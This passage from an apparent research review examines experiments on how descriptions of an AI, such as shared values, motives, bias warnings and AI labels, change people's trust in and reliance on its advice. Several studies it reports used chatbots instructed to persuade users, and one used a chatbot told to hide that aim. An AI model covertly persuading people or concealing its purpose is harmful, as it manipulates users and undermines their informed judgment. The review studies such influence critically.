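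They then ran a high-risk version with real participants. A robot that learned people's priorities from their choices earned more trust than one that didn't adapt, but only when its initial guess about those priorities was poor. But matching someone's values also changed the advice the robot gave. People may have trusted the adapting robot because its recommendations served them better, which is different from trusting an AI because of a description of its values.

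### Do people choose an AI that shares their values?

Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, used charts much like the one in Gao and colleagues' comparison arm. In the second of their two experiments, 116 people aged 18 to 28 completed a values questionnaire. Half then saw their own values plotted against those of two AIs, one with similar values and one with different values. The other half saw the same comparison with two humans. Everyone read six hypothetical decisions in finance, healthcare and human resources, rated how willing they would be to ask each adviser, and chose whose advice they would prefer to adopt.

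People strongly preferred the AI with similar values. The average preference was 0.92 standard deviations above zero for asking for advice and 1.63 for adopting it. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Shared values mattered less for an AI than for a human when the decision depended on values, but Li and Xu found no significant difference between AI and human advisers when it depended on facts. In their first experiment, 145 people who read conservative or open-minded statements from the advisers also preferred the more similar AI.

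Gao and colleagues' result may differ from Li and Xu's because people faced different choices. Li and Xu's participants had to choose between two AIs and had little except the charts to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues' participants had one autocomplete, which they could use or ignore, and most of its suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart. Li and Xu also recorded only what people said they would do. Someone who prefers the AI with values closer to their own might accept just as much advice from the other if it were the only one available.

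People don't always want an adviser that agrees with them either. Park and colleagues used a values questionnaire to build three AI advisers for each of 121 people in the United States and Britain. The first recommended the option that the person's values favored, citing those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who puts friendship above achievement to skip a friend's birthday party and prepare for work, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

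When participants chose which adviser to ask about eight dilemmas, they picked this third adviser 40% of the time, the one that matched both their decision and their reasons 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear another option, as long as the argument rests on something they care about. However, the researchers inferred each person's favored decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask what the person would do, so the adviser that supposedly disagreed with a participant may sometimes have recommended what they wanted.

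The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what each would recommend. They could also choose no adviser at all, and did so more often as the AI's role grew:

| What the AI would do | Chose no adviser |
|---|---|
| Give advice | 12% |
| Draft a message for the person to review | 27% |
| Act on the person's behalf | 38% |

The questions about giving advice and acting covered the same six tasks, such as screening job applicants and replying to a hostile comment. The rise from 12% to 38% therefore reflects how much control people would give up rather than a difference in the tasks. The drafting question used different situations, so its 27% is harder to compare.

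People with stronger value priorities were also more likely to refuse an adviser. The third of participants with the strongest priorities chose no adviser in 41% of their drafting choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. Building an adviser around someone's values may therefore do little to persuade the people who care most about their values to use it. These choices were hypothetical, and no participant had to follow any advice.

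People may also give less weight to agreeing with an AI than to agreeing with a person. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, which covers four experiments with 2,604 people, found that even participants who agreed with an AI's moral decision expected more future disagreement with it than with a human adviser. If people treat one shared conclusion as a coincidence, a chart of shared answers may not persuade them that the AI would agree with them about anything else.

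### Do people follow an AI that shares their values?

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, measured decisions instead of preferences. They gave online workers ethical dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. Some saw no recommendation, some saw recommendations from an AI with ethical values similar to theirs, and others saw recommendations from an AI with different values.

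The AI with different values had the larger effect on decisions overall. Yet when people and the AI disagreed, they were more likely to change their decision if the AI had similar values. These two findings sound contradictory, but an example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose each person decides 100 cases:

- An AI with similar values disagrees with the person in 20 cases. The person switches in half of them, so the AI changes 10 decisions.
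- An AI with different values disagrees in 60 cases. The person switches in only 30% of them, but the AI still changes 18 decisions.

The AI with different values is less persuasive each time it disagrees with the person, but it disagrees three times as often. A study that counts all changed decisions would show more reliance on that AI, while one that measures how often people change their decision when the AI disagrees would show more reliance on the AI with similar values.

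Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found the same pattern when they studied whether a computer's mistakes resembled people's. Their participants guessed people's ages, predicted whether defendants would commit another crime, or predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Each person gave an answer, saw a computer's answer and could then change their own. The researchers compared equally accurate computer advisers that made different mistakes, including one that was wrong on cases most people get wrong and another that was wrong on cases most people get right.

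| | Adviser with humanlike mistakes | Adviser with opposite mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that differed from the adviser's | 26% | 57% |
| Share of those that people switched | 43% | 26% |
| Share of all answers that people switched to the adviser's | 11% | 15% |

People also rated the adviser with humanlike mistakes as more useful, accurate and predictable, although it was no more accurate. Its similarity to them increased overreliance more than it increased the use of good advice. According to the researchers' regression, people who disagreed with a correct answer switched to it about 47% of the time if the adviser made humanlike mistakes and 36% if it made the opposite ones. When the adviser was wrong, they switched to its answer 34% and 12% of the time, respectively.

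Some of this difference probably comes from which questions each adviser gets wrong. An adviser that makes humanlike mistakes is wrong on hard questions, where people may be unsure of their own answers and easily persuaded, while one that makes the opposite mistakes is wrong on easy questions, where people can see the error. Something similar could happen with kidney patients, because an AI that weighs their needs much as I would should disagree with me mostly on close calls, where I would be most willing to change my decision. This would fit another of Narayanan and colleagues' findings, that the effect came from the values displayed in the AI's recommendations and not from people's perception that the AI was similar to them.

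A fairer test would give everyone the same advice on the same kinds of cases and vary only how often they had previously agreed with the AI. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) came close to this. The researchers asked 493 people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. During the first 15 cases, they switched between two equally accurate models so that the algorithm matched a person's own prediction on nine, five or one of the ten hardest cases. In the next 15, everyone saw predictions from the same model.

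Earlier agreement had little effect on whether people followed this model. Those who had agreed with the algorithm on five hard cases switched to its answer 9 percentage points more often than those who had agreed on one. This difference appeared only among people who hadn't learned the correct answers along the way, and it could be due to chance (one-sided p just under .07). Agreeing on nine cases produced no clear further increase. Among people who hadn't learned the answers, more agreement raised confidence in their own predictions. They may have taken the algorithm's agreement as a sign that they were good at the task, which would give them no reason to follow it when it disagreed.

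This result makes it less likely that similarity itself explains the higher switching rates in the other two studies. Similarity could still be the explanation, because the study could have missed a small effect, and agreeing about arrests is different from sharing values. Fogliato and colleagues suggest people might respond more strongly if they knew an algorithm's developer shared their values.

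In open-ended work, an AI can influence people even if its values oppose theirs. In *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*, Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) asked 180 Americans to brainstorm solutions to practical problems, once alone and once with a GPT-4 assistant. They instructed the assistant to support one side, support the other or stay neutral on issues of economic policy, automation and workplace hierarchy. GPT-4 then scored each person's final idea from 0 to 10 according to which side it favored, and its scores closely matched human raters' on a sample.

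People's ideas averaged 5.9 when they worked alone, 7.5 after a conversation with an assistant that favored the high end of the scale, and 3.7 after one with an assistant that favored the low end. An assistant with similar values tended to push people's ideas further in the direction they already favored, while one with opposing values tended to pull them toward the middle. But whether the assistant's values matched theirs made no significant difference to how people rated it or their own ideas. The assistants' values were expressed in their replies, not shown in a chart, so we can't tell from this study whether pointing out the mismatch would have made people more resistant.

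## Does telling people what an AI is like, or what it wants, change how they use it?

Descriptions of an AI can also concern its motives ("it wants to sell you something") or its role ("it is a tool"). Motives may matter even when values are shared, as when a client discounts a financial adviser's advice on learning that the adviser earns a commission. In a widely reported experiment, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told different people that the same chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 2023). The descriptions changed how people rated the chatbot, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone followed its advice. Most later experiments that did record behavior found that descriptions changed it much less than they changed people's opinions.

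### A caring, manipulative or neutral chatbot

The researchers asked 310 people to try out a mental health chatbot for up to about 30 minutes and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each person first read one of three statements, which Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says* paraphrases. One group read that the AI had no motives and was an ordinary text completion program. Another read that it had learned empathy in training, and a third read that it was manipulative and would act nice only to sell a service. About half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

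Afterwards, people said what they thought the chatbot's motive was. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reported that 88% of the caring group, 79% of the no-motive group and 44% of the manipulative group believed the statement they had read. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) put the figure for the manipulative group at 24%.

The supplementary tables from Pataranutaporn and colleagues support the lower figure. They don't list how many people chose each motive, but the counts can be worked out from the average ratings. For example, whole-number ratings from 16 people always average to a multiple of one sixteenth. By this calculation, only 16 of the 160 people who used GPT-3 thought it was manipulative. Even if all 16 were among the 52 who had read that it was, they would make up 31% of that group. The 88% must also exclude ELIZA users, since only about 15 of the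 150 thought it was caring.

Most people who read that the chatbot was manipulative did not believe this after talking to it. Pataranutaporn suggested to Axios that people have a positivity bias and may want to judge an AI for themselves. The conversation may also have changed their minds, because those who expected a sales pitch probably did not get one.

### The statement and the belief

The researchers randomly assigned which statement each person read, but not what that person came to believe about the chatbot's motive. The table gives the average ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot, from 1 to 7, grouped first by the statement people read and then by the motive they believed the chatbot had. The bracketed numbers of people come from the same calculation.

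| | Read "caring" (54) | Read "no motives" (54) | Read "manipulative" (52) | Believed caring (78) | Believed no motives (63) | Believed manipulative (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.17 | 4.37 | 2.38 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.42 | 3.67 | 2.94 |
| Effective at giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.73 | 3.43 | 2.13 |

The statements affected all three ratings (p = .0005, .0004 and .02). People who read that the AI was caring rated its trustworthiness 1.3 points higher than people who read that it was manipulative. The gap was 2.8 points when people were grouped by what they believed about its motives, but that doesn't measure the effect of the statements, because the researchers asked about motives after the conversation. Someone who found the chatbot unhelpful may have decided for that reason that it was manipulative.

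The manipulative statement lowered ratings of trustworthiness by 0.8 points compared with the neutral one, but barely changed ratings of the advice. People apparently became more suspicious of the AI's motives without thinking its advice was worse. If reliance depends mainly on trust in an AI's competence, as *Personalized to Persuade* suggests, a warning about its motives might not reduce reliance. Conversations were also about equally long in all three groups.

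With ELIZA, the statements made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that descriptions matter more for a sophisticated AI. This is plausible because a chatbot has to be fairly convincing before anyone can believe that it cares. But ELIZA's average ratings were all 2.02 or lower, close to the bottom of the scale, so a negative description could hardly have lowered them. ELIZA's users reported the most frustration if they had read that it was caring (14.4 out of 20) and the least if they had read that it was manipulative (11.4). Those who expected a caring chatbot may have been disappointed, but the researchers compared so many ratings that one or two differences could have arisen by chance.

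### Can a user's expectations change the AI's replies?

A language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so its replies depend partly on how the user writes. A suspicious user may write curtly, receive a cooler reply, and take it as confirmation that the AI doesn't care. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this a feedback loop. They looked for it by using software to score how positive or negative each message was.

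Among GPT-3 users who thought the AI was manipulative, both the users' messages and the AI's became more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who thought it was caring, the AI's messages became slightly more positive according to one of two scoring programs, but the users' messages showed no trend. Conversations with ELIZA showed little sign of a feedback loop in either direction.

This is weak evidence that a description can set off such a loop. The researchers grouped the conversations by what people believed about the chatbot, but its replies may have become negative first and made people suspicious. Grouping the conversations by the statement people had read would be a better test. The negative trend also comes from only 16 people, and the published p-values are consistent with a test that treated their roughly 400 messages as independent observations. The trend was small,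 at most about a tenth of a point over 50 messages on a scale from −1 to 1.

If the loop is real, it complicates experiments on framing, because two people who read different descriptions might write to a live chatbot differently and get different advice. Researchers can keep the advice the same by giving everyone identical prewritten answers.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) used prewritten answers in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They made three videos about language models in general, each just under five minutes long. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, but one presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools for certain tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions. In the first study,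 470 Americans watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating from 2.40 to 2.76 out of 7. People who watched it credited language models with more emotional and cognitive capacities, but not with bodily ones such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. However, people trusted language models' output less after the companion video (4.31) than after the tool video (4.77).

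Nine months later, in August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video raised these ratings. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones also contradicted themselves. One, for example, said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that diving there is completely banned.

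The videos made no significant difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Gave the same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Each of these figures has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the videos could have had a small effect. The measure also overstates reliance, because people didn't answer before seeing Theta's response, and someone guessing at random would agree with it half the time. The videos were about language models in general, and a description of Theta itself might have had more influence.

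The machine video did make people less likely to agree with self-contradictory answers. Those who had watched it agreed with 57% of them, compared with an average of 62% across all four groups, but were no less likely to agree with consistent answers. The explanation of how a model produces text may have encouraged them to read its answers more closely. But half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so noticing a contradiction didn't help people choose the right option.

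### Does a friendly manner increase reliance?

An AI can also suggest a role through how it talks. This could affect people much as framing does, though it isn't strictly framing because the AI's own words change. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with two AI agents. Players saw a question and the start of a reply, such as "I believe it's...", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They earned points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. The agents differed only in that one began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

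People rated the agent that used greetings as 33% warmer and 8% more competent, but relied on it only 1.7% more. The paper's summary instead features a 30% difference in reliance on agents that people see as more competent. That figure comes from grouping the 50 participants by how competent they thought the greeting agent was, so it has the same weakness as grouping people by the motive they believed in. People already inclined to rely on an agent may also have rated it as competent.

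Other research suggests that people can see technology as warmer without trusting it more. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, people rated technology as much more empathetic after five days of friendly AI chats than after five days of keeping a journal (68 versus 52), but their trust in chatbots was the same after both. Reminders that an AI is an AI may reduce trust. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people who read simulated conversations reported less trust in a chatbot's competence when it said it wasn't human, although the study collected only ratings.

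In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied less on phrases like "I believe it's..." when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They seem to have learned what counted as confident for each agent, which a description given at the start could not have taught them.

### Do people perform better when they think an AI is helping?

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Pataranutaporn told ASU News (*Friend or foe?*) that this idea inspired the experiment on motives. Other researchers have tested it more literally, by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI.

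Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and said that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, for example by analyzing their faces through a webcam. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, participants expected to do better with the AI. In the second, they still thought afterwards that they had done better with it, but participants did not make significantly fewer errors in either experiment.

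Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, tested whether a bad description would remove this optimism. They told 33 people that an AI system had worsened earlier users' performance, raised their stress and was unreliable. They told another 31 that it had improved performance and was reliable. Everyone then had to identify letters flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, with the supposed AI switched on half of the time.

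People expected to do better with the AI even after reading that it made users perform worse. They gave reasons like the one in the paper's title. Their estimates of their own score, averaged from before and after the task, were 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Those who read the negative description were about half a point less optimistic on a seven-point scale. This difference fell short of the researchers' threshold, so the description may have had a small effect that the study could not confirm.

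Some people may not have taken the description in. The researchers checked this online with 90 people who all read the negative version, half of whom had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half rated their expected performance with the AI at 4.6, where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.1 for the others. They did not expect to get more answers right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. A negative description can lower expectations if people have to read it properly, but few users of a real product have to.

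In the letter task, people responded 7 milliseconds (about 1%) faster when they thought the AI was on, and got 90.1% of answers right instead of 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues attribute this to a placebo effect. But only 27 of the 64 people said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the improvement didn't depend on how much they had believed, which is hard to explain if belief was the cause.

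A more recent experiment found no improvement. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. The researchers described the mouse as ordinary, as having predictive AI, or as using AI and a body sensor. Either AI description raised expected performance from 3.6 out of 7 to about 5.6, but speed and accuracy stayed almost the same. Ratings of workload and usability didn't improve either, though in interviews many participants described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster. With only 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

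These experiments measured performance, and a person can't click much faster just by wanting to. Reliance is more a matter of choice, so it might respond more to expectations. The evidence is mixed. Villa and colleagues (cited by Kloft and colleagues) found that people took more risks when they had high expectations of a sham AI. But Leffrang and Mueller (cited by von Felten and colleagues) found that labeling a statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much of its advice they took.

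Descriptions seem to have more influence when people are choosing which AI to use. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), an experiment with 365 people, found that showing how much energy two models used multiplied the odds of choosing the efficient one by more than 12. If a fifth of people would have chosen it anyway, about three quarters would choose it after seeing the energy use. People who chose the efficient model rated its quality lower than people who chose the larger model rated theirs, but the two groups wrote similar prompts. The ratings may partly reflect differences between the groups, since people chose their own model. Li and Xu's participants also had strong preferences when choosing between two AIs, so a label might matter a good deal when people are choosing a model but very little once they start using it.

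### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

If people read that a chatbot is caring and are later asked whether it seemed caring, they can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. Psychologists call clues to the expected answer demand characteristics. These could explain why descriptions change ratings more than behavior. It is easy to agree with researchers on a rating scale, but someone deciding how long food takes to reach the stomach may not realize that the question is related to an earlier video.

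Several results are hard to explain as people trying to please the researchers. ELIZA's users read the same statements and answered the same questions as GPT-3's, but at most 15 of the 54 who read that ELIZA was caring said that it was. People who only wanted to please the researchers could have called either chatbot caring. Most people who read that the chatbot was manipulative also didn't say that it was, and Kloft and colleagues' participants stayed optimistic about an AI that the researchers had described as harmful.

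*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants. Telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects of the treatments, which suggests that people who guess a study's purpose often don't act on it. They might still act on it in a half-hour conversation about mental health, where they may feel more personally involved than in a short survey.

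An experiment's design can reduce the risk. *Can Humans Detect AI?* showed each person only one version of the message, so nobody could compare versions and work out what the researchers had changed. Its main measure was the text people wrote as part of the task. Gao and colleagues took both precautions, which makes it less likely that their participants used less AI text just to be helpful. The placebo experiments in which each person worked both with and without the supposed AI needed fewer people, but they are more exposed to the risk. Interviews can help, and none of von Felten and colleagues' participants said they suspected a deception, even when asked directly. But people who have guessed the truth may not admit it.

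The points in Zhou and colleagues' game also didn't affect anyone's pay, so players lost no money by going along with what they thought the researchers wanted. Researchers could test whether a statement about an AI's motives changes reliance by giving each person one statement, showing everyone the same prewritten advice, some of it wrong, and paying for correct decisions. Participants who followed the "caring" AI's wrong advice out of politeness would then earn less.

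## Do warnings of bias or persuasion weaken an AI's influence?

Some warnings weaken an AI's influence, at least in conversations about politics. In two large research programs from 2026, people changed their minds less after reading that an AI leaned against their party, or that an AI can be instructed to persuade them. Both programs were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. A milder notice about bias made no detectable difference, and neither did labels identifying a message as AI-written. The two experiments that disclosed a commercial interest found no clear evidence that the disclosure protected people.

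### Warning people that ChatGPT leans against their party

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Each person rated their agreement with one such belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

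Before the conversation, the four arms saw different screens:

- The control arm saw a waiting screen with no information about the AI.
- The second arm read a general notice. It described ChatGPT as trained on diverse material and designed to be balanced, added that some limitations remain, and advised people to treat its answers as helpful rather than definitive.
- The third arm read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. Republicans read that it had a liberal skew, and Democrats that it had a conservative one.
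- The fourth arm read a similar message with added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photo of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans read about his $200,000 donation to help reelect Joe Biden, and Democrats about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement (0–4 scale) | Relative reduction in persuasion |
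|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | |
| General notice | about 1.17 | 2% |
| AI leans against your party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest message's true effect could lie anywhere between 16% and 40% less persuasion. It also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their original belief, from 34.4% in the control group to 22.1%. The photo and donations added little to the simpler message. The general notice's 2% reduction could easily be chance, since its true effect could lie anywhere between 17% less persuasion and 12% more.

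Republicans and Democrats read opposite descriptions of the same AI, and the descriptions weakened its influence on both. The effect looked somewhat larger among Democrats, but that difference could be due to chance. Republicans in the control group were already more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, so Republicans may have learned less from the warning.

The percentages depend on how much the AI persuaded people in the control arm, which is uncertain. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had agreed at least moderately with a mistaken belief. Some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time even without a conversation, because people's answers vary. If so, the AI's real influence was smaller than 1.20 points, and the strongest message removed more than 28% of it. The absolute difference of 0.34 points doesn't have this problem, because participants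 in all four arms were selected the same way.

### Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives other than giving accurate information. Participants also read that models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

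In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans each discussed one political question with Grok 4.5. The 15 possible questions covered subjects such as gun sales, the death penalty and the minimum wage. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. Participants in one arm of the second study also read which answer the AI had been instructed to promote.

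| Study | Warning | Change in persuasion (100-point scale) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| 15 political questions | General | −3.23 | −6.51 to +0.04 |
| 15 political questions | General, plus the AI's direction | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

Naming the direction made no detectable difference (p = .86). The second study was too small to rule out a difference of about three points in either direction. But people may have had little use for the extra information, because the AI's first message would usually make clear which side it was on.

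Orchinik and Rand report that, with both studies pooled, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, or 2.06 points on a 100-point scale. With a reduction that small in absolute terms, few people who read the warning would have ended up with a very different opinion because of it.

These two figures are hard to reconcile, because 2.06 is only about a quarter of the average shift in the control arms, which was 8.42 points. The averages weight topics differently, so they don't have to match exactly, but the method behind the 48.1% may also exaggerate the effect. The researchers calculated a percentage for each topic and gave more weight to the percentages that seemed more precise. In the second study, each topic had only about 27 people per arm, so chance could easily move a group's average by several points.

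Suppose a warning has no effect and people normally shift by 8 points. If one topic's control group happens to shift by 12, the warning seems to have reduced persuasion by a third. Dividing by 12 instead of 8 also makes the percentage look more precise, so this topic gets more weight in the average. If another control group shifts by only 4, the warning seems to have doubled persuasion, but that percentage looks very imprecise and gets little weight. The average can therefore show a reduction when there is none. This can't explain the whole result, because the first study found a clear reduction with about 1,000 people in each arm. The evidence seems to support a reduction of between a quarter and a half.

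The warning did not significantly change people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with a margin of error from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their strongest message reduced trust in AI chatbots by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but statistically significant effect. The two results are compatible, since a tenth of a standard deviation might be only about two points on a 100-point scale. In both programs, the warnings changed how far people followed a particular AI more than how much they trusted AI in general.

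### Is it enough to say that a message comes from an AI?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this kind of disclosure with a statement of the chatbot's purpose. They asked 1,500 British adults to talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Everyone read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, and the chatbot had the same instructions in all three arms of the experiment.

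One group saw no label. Another saw a card stating that the chatbot was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The third saw the same card with an added statement that the chatbot had instructions to change participants' opinions and not to reveal that it was trying to. This card also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted part of its instructions.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points from the AI label. People noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so almost nobody learned anything new from the label.

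Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to change its persuasiveness much, even when people would otherwise be unsure who wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a short argument written by GPT-4o about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author. Only 31% of the third group thought an AI had written the argument, compared with 94.6% of those who saw the AI label.

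The label clearly changed what people believed about the author, but not how much the argument persuaded them. Support for the policies rose by almost 10 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they intended to share it. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, so a plain "AI-generated" label could have had a different effect.

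Labels seemed to have more influence in earlier research. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. In another, people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but rated its advice just as highly and were as willing to use it. Both experiments relied on ratings, though, and a label might lower ratings without changing how much an argument changes people's minds.

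### Why did one general warning work and another fail?

Both DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice and Orchinik and Rand's general warning described language models in general, and neither mentioned which side the AI would take. Yet only the second clearly reduced persuasion. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Orchinik and Rand |
|---|---|---|
| Problem described | Imperfect neutrality | Possible instructions to persuade or manipulate |
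| Reassurance | AI is designed to be balanced, and companies try to reduce bias | Some mistakes are honest |
| Topics | Economic questions with an expert consensus | Contested political questions |
| Position the AI argued for | The economists' view | Usually the opposite of the person's own view |
| Reduction in persuasion | 2% | 46% |

The wording seems the most likely explanation. A warning about accidental bias gives people reason to think an answer may be slightly off, but not that anyone is trying to change their mind. The notice was also at least as reassuring as critical, and some people may have finished it thinking ChatGPT was fairly reliable. DiGiuseppe and Robison's AI had instructions to persuade, like Orchinik and Rand's, but the notice didn't mention them.

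It may also be more important to warn people that a model has been told to persuade them than that it has partisan views. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked voters to discuss policy issues with various models. Models told to argue for one side shifted people's attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models given no such instructions. The researchers detected no persuasion by the models without instructions, even though many of them expressed strongly partisan positions on particular topics.

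Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results also suggest that stating the AI's purpose matters. However, their full disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide something might make people suspicious whatever its aim.

The topics also differed, so wording isn't the only possible explanation. On an economic question, an AI may offer facts that a person has never considered and can't easily answer, even if they are wary. On the death penalty or same-sex marriage, most people already know arguments for their own side and can recall them when a warning prompts them to. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning might work differently on factual beliefs.

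The two results may also be closer than they look. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice could have reduced persuasion by as much as 17%. If Orchinik and Rand's absolute figures are a better guide than their percentages, their warnings reduced it by about a quarter, and possibly by as little as about 9%.

A direct test would assign both warnings at random within the same experiment, with the same AI and topics. It would also need versions that separate the differences in wording. For example, people could read one of these statements, with or without a sentence about companies' efforts to keep the AI balanced:

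- "This AI may be biased because of the material it learned from."
- "This AI may have instructions to change your opinion."

Half of the conversations could concern economic facts and half contested political questions, to show whether the topic matters. By a rough calculation from Orchinik and Rand's figures, reliably detecting a two-point difference between two warnings would take about 600 people per arm with a scale that averages several questions, as in their first study. With a single question, as in their second, it would take more than 2,000 per arm. Testing whether that difference depends on the topic would take even more people.

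### How do warned people resist?

People warned that an AI is biased might decide it isn't worth listening to, type a few words and wait for the conversation to end. DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for signs of this in the transcripts. They had another model, GPT-5 mini, read two conversations at a time and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative. Each conversation was in about 30 comparisons, and the researchers turned the results into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. They scored dismissiveness the same way.

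People who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more than the control group, but they were not detectably more dismissive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly found that people who knew the chatbot's purpose sent slightly more messages than people who saw no label (3.4 versus 3.0 after the two required rounds). Those who knew its purpose also reported looking for flaws in its arguments more often.

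DiGiuseppe and Robison explain their result as motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence in a way that protects something they care about, such as loyalty to a party. A Republican who reads that ChatGPT has a liberal skew may look for reasons to reject whatever it argues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instead favor persuasion knowledge, the idea that people learn over time how advertisers and campaigners try to influence them, and become more critical when they recognize an attempt. On this account, a warning helps people see a conversation as persuasion when they might otherwise have taken it as neutral information.

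Both explanations predict that warned people will argue more, but they differ on who should be affected most. If people are defending their party, the warning should work best on strong partisans, on people who dislike the other party, and on those whose mistaken belief matches their own party's position. DiGiuseppe and Robison checked all three and found no significant differences. The effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure also didn't depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand. Differences are harder to detect in smaller groups, so these checks can't rule out motivated reasoning, but they give it little support.

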